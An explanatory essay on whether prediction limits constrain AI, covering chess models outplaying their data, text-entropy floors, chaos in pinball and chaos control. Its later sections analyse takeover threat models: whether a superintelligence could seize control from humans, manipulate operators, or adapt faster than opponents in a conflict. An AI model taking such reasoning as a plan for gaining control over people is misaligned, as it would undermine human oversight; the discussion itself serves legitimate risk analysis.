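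These experiments show that loss on text can fall below the human level. They also show that prediction skill can be a poor guide to other abilities, because in 2022 people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better than people partly because they stored more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

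### Chess models that outplayed their data

Chess gives a more direct test of the ceiling, because ratings measure playing strength separately from prediction. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models received only the moves and results, not the players' ratings or the rules.

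The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when their temperature was set low, so that they nearly always played the move with the highest predicted probability. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would. At a temperature of T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so lowering the temperature makes it play the most probable moves more often.

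Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position. In one case, the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. In the other, 50% of all players make the same tempting mistake and 10% choose a third move.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move, scattered mistakes | Chance of the good move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

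A low temperature works like a majority vote, removing mistakes that differ from player to player but making a shared mistake more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if each player is equally likely to have supplied any training example, a model at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best player, because its average score is the average of the players' scores.

A vote can also combine different kinds of expertise. Suppose two experts answer questions with ten possible answers, and each is always right in one field and guesses at random in the other. Each scores 55% on an even mix of the two fields. In both fields, a model that imitates the pair equally gives the right answer a probability of 55% and each wrong answer 5%, so it scores 100% if it always chooses the likeliest answer.

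The improvement in chess came from a small share of positions. In an analysis of 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues think its training data were not varied enough. In common positions, these players' moves were less diverse than those of weaker players. They say a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise. If stronger players know ideas that almost everyone rated 1500 lacks, the model cannot learn those ideas by combining the 1500-rated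 players' votes.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues disproves a strict ceiling at the level of the best person in the training data, but the improvement came from removing errors. They say it gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. Training on noisy chemical measurements likewise cancels out independent errors but leaves shared ones.

### How low is the floor for text?

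The best-known estimate of the irreducible loss for text, 1.69 nats per token, comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with a constant, which is this estimate, plus power-law terms in model size and amount of training data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit, which gave a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla researchers later confirmed. It had also produced confidence intervals for other results that were so narrow they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

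The correction lowers the estimate of how much is left to learn. For the Chinchilla model itself, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit leaves 0.23 nats per token of reducible loss, while the new one leaves 0.16. For program code, the fit in *Scaling Laws for Code* that gave a substantial floor put that floor at only about 0.22.

Newer studies cast doubt on a single floor for text. In the mid-20th century, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by having people guess the next letter. He put it at about one bit per character and thought that context beyond about 100 characters barely helped. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated the exercise with four language models. The models' loss on web pages was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters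 of context.

Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, and these losses are upper limits on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found no sign that the loss levels off in web text, though in poetry it seemed to approach a plateau at a higher value. They say their results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. The conjecture cannot hold for all text, because a diary that records a fair coin flip every day, for example, adds at least one bit per entry however long the diary gets.

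A long context may help because it reveals what kind of text the model is reading. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to uncertainty about the text's "effective grammar", the hidden rules behind that text. A Kalman filter similarly uses earlier readings to estimate a hidden state. But *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) warns that entropy estimates for language converge extremely slowly, so a trend over any finite length may not continue.

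The loss also depends on the type of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories with a 70-billion-parameter model. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. The loss was lower on children's stories and higher on modern poetry.

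| Source | Text | Estimate | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English | About 1 bit per character | Estimate from human guesses |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla's training text | 1.69 nats per token | Fitted floor, from a faulty fit |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same | 1.82 nats per token | Corrected fitted floor |
| Scheibner and colleagues | Web pages | Still falling at about 10,000 characters | Upper limit on the entropy |
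| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | 2.56 nats per token | Upper limit on the entropy |

The values per token are not directly comparable because the texts and the tokens differ. For example, the Reddit result does not contradict the lower fitted floors, since fiction may be harder to predict than Chinchilla's training text.

### New mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. One of OpenAI's internal models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that most mathematicians had believed arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones. A majority vote among mathematicians could not have produced this result, because most of them held the view it disproved.

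However, the model had probably learned from more than text prediction. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, and developers usually train such models further with reinforcement learning. When Scientific American asked how OpenAI had trained an earlier model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI researcher described reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* also says that the team applied general-purpose reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

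Long searches also help AI go beyond what people knew. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, quotes OpenAI as saying that its AI agents found the solution after about 88 hours, and that writing and checking a formal version took another 17. OpenAI started the search after hearing rumours of other people's progress, and credit for the result is in dispute, so the Erdős result is a clearer example.

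These discoveries refute a human ceiling for systems that start from human text and then learn or search in other ways, but they don't show how far text prediction alone could go. Silver and Sutton's main claim was about imitation "in isolation", and they had already pointed to mathematics as a field where experience helps. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

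The results fit less well with Sutton's stronger view that language models are the wrong starting point. In the interview, he treated mathematics as a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to observe the physical world. Researchers could isolate the contribution of text prediction by giving the same search time and proof checker to two versions of a model, one with reinforcement learning and one without.

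### Text compared with physical data

| | Human writing | Physical measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the unpredictable part | Writers' choices and the events they report | Chaos, instrument noise and unobserved state |
| Effect of a better instrument | None, since the text is already exact | Less noise and a better estimate of the current state |
| Extra inputs that could lower the floor | The writer's notes, or data on the events | More sensors, or measurements of hidden variables |
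| Repeating the measurement | The same writer cannot write a passage afresh | Often possible in a laboratory, but not for weather or particle collisions |
| What a model at the floor would know | The probability of every continuation, including mistakes | The probability of every reading, including instrument errors |

A text file records every character exactly. Even a typing error is part of what the model has to predict, so there is no measurement noise for a better instrument to remove. More information about the writer or the subject can still improve predictions. For example, a model given yesterday's temperature readings can predict yesterday's weather report better than one given only older reports. As with the soil-moisture sensor, the extra input creates a new task with a lower irreducible loss.

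Unpredictable word choices also differ from sensor noise. Many readings from a noisy thermometer can reveal the true temperature, but when a writer chooses "big" over "large", there is usually no correct word to recover. Much of the entropy of text may come from choices like this, and a model that cannot predict them isn't missing useful knowledge about the world. But when a doctor writes down a temperature, the uncertainty comes from the patient and the thermometer, so the lowest achievable loss on that passage depends partly on physical limits.

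A model could predict its data perfectly without learning the truth behind them. A perfect predictor of solubility measurements would reproduce the errors that laboratories share, and a perfect predictor of text would repeat a common myth wherever a typical writer would. The text model might also learn that the myth is false, because the facts would help it predict other passages, such as reports of experiments.

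A perfect text predictor could therefore know more than any single writer, but training on text rewards only knowledge that helps predict what people write. Suppose a telescope has recorded a kind of star that no astronomer has noticed. A model trained on the images could learn to predict how the star's brightness changes, while one trained on astronomers' papers could learn about it only by inferring from what they wrote about other stars.

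## Whether limits on prediction limit what an AI can do

Chaos and noise limit every predictor, however intelligent. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated whether these limits restrict what a very capable AI could do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking ability, memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. They argue that chaos theory can prove low upper limits on some of its skills.

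The argument concerns headroom, the gap between human skill and the best possible skill. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom because nearly everyone learns to force a draw as a child. Chess had a lot of headroom, and computers have outplayed the best people since 1997. Forecasting a chaotic system far ahead has little headroom because nothing can do it well.

### The pinball calculation

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of 5 cm. The player launches it once and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible. To see how an error in the launch grows, compare two nearly identical shots:

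1. The shots approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance d apart.
2. They hit the curved surface at points where it faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R.
3. Reflection doubles the difference, so the shots leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
4. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one shot could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed the disk.

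The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation underestimates how fast the error grows, because it treats the shots as parallel before every bounce when they are already spreading apart. With the spreading included, the error grows sixfold at the first bounce and about 6.9-fold at each later one, even on the path where it grows most slowly, which runs straight back and forth between two disks. An atom-sized error on that path reaches 2 cm after 10 bounces.

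Heninger also says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams. At 1 metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, enough to predict about 18 bounces. Rough surfaces and the thermal motion of atoms would make the path unpredictable sooner. Either way, the number of predictable bounces is small. Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3 bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely adds only 7 more.

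### From low ceilings to AI advantage

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that if people with specialised AI tools were already near the limit of what is possible in most important skills, a more intelligent AI trying to take control from them would have only a small advantage. The page also rejects scenarios in which a single remark from an AI to its operator sets off a long, planned chain of events that ends in catastrophe, because a chaotic system somewhere along the chain would make the outcome unpredictable.

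AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to manipulation. Chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so AI Impacts doubts that an AI could simulate a particular brain accurately for longer than that. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because an AI that knew the starting state precisely enough could predict many Lyapunov times ahead. An AI also doesn't need to predict every thought to persuade someone. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable and that rules of thumb about people may work better than a detailed simulation.

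Barak and Edelman made a related argument about planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one that AI runs entirely. A customer can test an engineer's design before using it, but it takes years to find out whether a ten-year strategy works. They argue that the world is so unpredictable at long range that sophisticated forecasts do no better than simple rules. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage as an engineer and a much smaller one, if any, as a chief executive.

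Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85 above, and mayors 0.6 above. If information-processing ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

In the same data, the heads of larger companies score higher, rising from 0.4 for those with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest group, so ability may matter for long-term decisions too. AI Impacts suggests that companies could be trading some ability for other qualities, such as charisma. It also doubts that people with specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

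### Avoiding, correcting and betting

The main objection comes from how professionals play pinball. Heninger acknowledges that they avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Critics commenting on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argue that a limit on predicting bounces is therefore not a limit on skill. One quotes the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they tire.

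The calculation allows the player to act only once, at launch, but a real player acts again whenever the ball returns. One commenter points out that fusion reactors contain extremely chaotic plasma, which would escape in milliseconds without high-speed control. Fast corrections can make up for poor forecasts. Stronger interventions can too. For example, an agent free to ignore the rules could put a magnet under the board.

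Another example from the comments gives an agent a choice between an action with chaotic consequences and one that always earns the highest possible reward. The best agent always chooses the second action, so it never needs to learn anything about the chaos.

An agent that can neither avoid nor correct an outcome can still use probabilities to bet on it. The logistic map at r = 4 spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, so someone who bets at even odds that it will be above 0.1 at step 100 wins about 80% of the time. Even a much smaller advantage adds up over many bets. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money bets has a better than 99.99% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets. Predictions that are only slightly better than chance can therefore give an agent a large advantage over many decisions, though they help little with a decision that comes only once.

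A more general objection is that the same argument would imply that people can't achieve much either, yet they plan and build things successfully despite facing the same chaos. Chaos would prevent an AI from doing much better only if people had already found most of the world's useful regularities, and the pinball calculation gives no reason to believe that.

One commenter argued that there is a low ceiling on what an AI can do, because intelligence cannot replace missing information or resources. Even a perfect Go player, for example, would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that an AI only has to beat people, not overcome the limits set by physics. The Go example does not show which side would have the head start in a real conflict.

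### Steering chaos with small pushes

The replies about feedback have a mathematical basis. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Such a system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns. They are unstable, so the system passes close to each one and then moves away. The method, known as OGY after its inventors, works like this:

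1. Record the system and choose a repeating pattern worth keeping.
2. Measure how quickly the system leaves that pattern, and how an adjustable setting changes its next state.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the pattern.
4. Adjust the setting slightly so that the next state falls on the pattern, or on a path that leads back to it.
5. Measure again and repeat.

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, apply it to the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), at r = 3.8, where the map is chaotic. The simplest pattern is the value 0.7368, which the map leaves unchanged. If x is slightly off this value, the gap grows 1.8-fold at each step and switches sides. Raising r by a small amount raises the next x by 0.1939 times as much. The push that cancels the error is therefore

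change in r = 1.8 × (x − 0.7368)/0.1939.

Suppose x is 0.74. Without a push, the next value is 0.7311, which misses the target by 0.0057. The formula gives a push of 0.0293, which raises r to 3.8293 for one step. The next value is then 0.73676, which misses the target by 0.00008.

| Step | x without control | x with control | Change in r for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | +0.0293 |
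| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.7181 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.7692 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.6746 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |

The largest push changes r by less than 1%. Ott and Spano (1995) point out in *Controlling Chaos* that the sensitivity preventing long-range prediction also lets tiny pushes control the system.

Controlling a system takes much less foresight than predicting it. If a sensor reads x with an error of 0.0001, each push leaves x about 0.00018 from the target of 0.7368. The next reading and push correct that error before it can grow, so x stays close to the target as long as the readings and pushes continue. A forecast from a single such reading would be useless within about 20 steps.

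### How much a controller must observe

The controller's readings still have to supply information at least as fast as the instability adds uncertainty. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum number of bits per step as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the factors by which errors grow per step in each unstable direction. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) cites earlier work for the same minimum when holding a nonlinear system at a steady state.

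In the logistic-map example, the minimum rate is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits per step. For a pinball bouncing straight between two disks, it is about 2.8 bits per bounce. Aiming the ball to within an atom's width supplies about 28 bits at the start, enough for 10 bounces. A device that could nudge the ball after every bounce could in principle keep it bouncing between the disks indefinitely if it received slightly more than 2.8 bits per bounce.

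A controller needs less information for some goals. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studies how to keep a system inside a region without holding it to one pattern. The controller only has to counteract the part of the instability that would carry the system out of the region. If the region contains a chaotic attractor that keeps the system inside, the controller may need no continuing information.

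An OGY controller has to wait for the system to approach the pattern. In a one-dimensional map, halving the largest allowed push doubles the average wait. In the example, limiting the push to 0.03 would mean waiting about 155 steps if x visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often. Noise can also knock the system away from the pattern, and then the wait starts again. Ott and colleagues say their method is ineffective if this happens frequently.

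The controller also needs a setting it can change to move the system in the right direction, and it must react quickly. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, handle slow equipment by calculating each push one or more cycles in advance. In the logistic-map example, one extra step of delay would multiply the effect of a sensor error by another factor of 1.8. Feedback therefore replaces a long forecast with one that covers only the delay in the control loop.

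By 2000, researchers had used chaos control on lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. But Boccaletti and colleagues wrote that how to control patterns spread over space, such as those in turbulent fluids, was an open question. The atmosphere is a much larger system of this kind. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but controlling it would require new adjustments every day.

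### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that chaos limits long forecasts and that control can sometimes get around the limit. AI Impacts lists the point about control among its caveats, along with the difficulty of proving that complicated real systems are chaotic. The two sides disagree about how many important tasks depend on long forecasts that can't be corrected along the way, and about how close people already are to the limit on each task.

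| Task | Chances to correct along the way | Room above human skill |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting many bounces from one launch | None | From about 3 bounces to about 10 |
| Forecasting daily weather | None after issuing the forecast | Several days, if the two-week limit holds |
| Scoring points at pinball | Whenever the ball returns | Little, if professionals can play for days |
| Proving a theorem | At every step | Large, judging by the results of 2026 |
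| Running a company for ten years | Many, but feedback is slow and ambiguous | Unknown |
| Causing a distant event with one remark | None | Little, because nobody can do it reliably |

The low-ceiling argument is strongest for tasks that give no chance to correct errors. Chaos sets no clear limit on several of the other tasks, which matter more for judging AI. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a theorem does not change while someone is proving it.

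Kaj Sotala's review of research on expertise, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that limits on prediction place "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to expect them to fall near human ability, which depends on unrelated constraints such as the brain's energy supply and the size of the birth canal.

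Some of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast political events. After the first year, its best participants, called superforecasters, had an error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. Random guessing scores 0.5. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The project had picked them for their first-year results, so luck probably explains part of their first-year lead, but their score improved to 0.07 in the second year. Most people were therefore well short of the limit on how accurately these questions could be forecast, though most of the questions were about events within about a year.

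The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers at longer-range forecasts. According to Sotala, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasts are impossible. Tetlock's result is consistent with a low ceiling on how well anyone can predict these events, but also with the evidence containing patterns that neither group could find. Weather forecasting was also mostly guesswork until better theory made it clear what to measure.

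Sotala concludes that an AI could not write a complete plan for world conquest in advance, but could still adapt to new situations faster than its opponents. This conclusion fits the control results better than the view that an AI could predict everything, or the view that limits on prediction would keep its abilities low in general. If Sotala is right, the AI's advantage would depend on what it can observe and change, and how quickly.

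Researchers could test this by giving people and AI systems the same simulated company or power grid to run, and varying how often they receive new data and can act. If Barak and Edelman are right, the AI's lead should shrink as the gaps between updates grow. If the AI kept its lead through long gaps, that would suggest people were further from the limits of prediction than Barak and Edelman assume.
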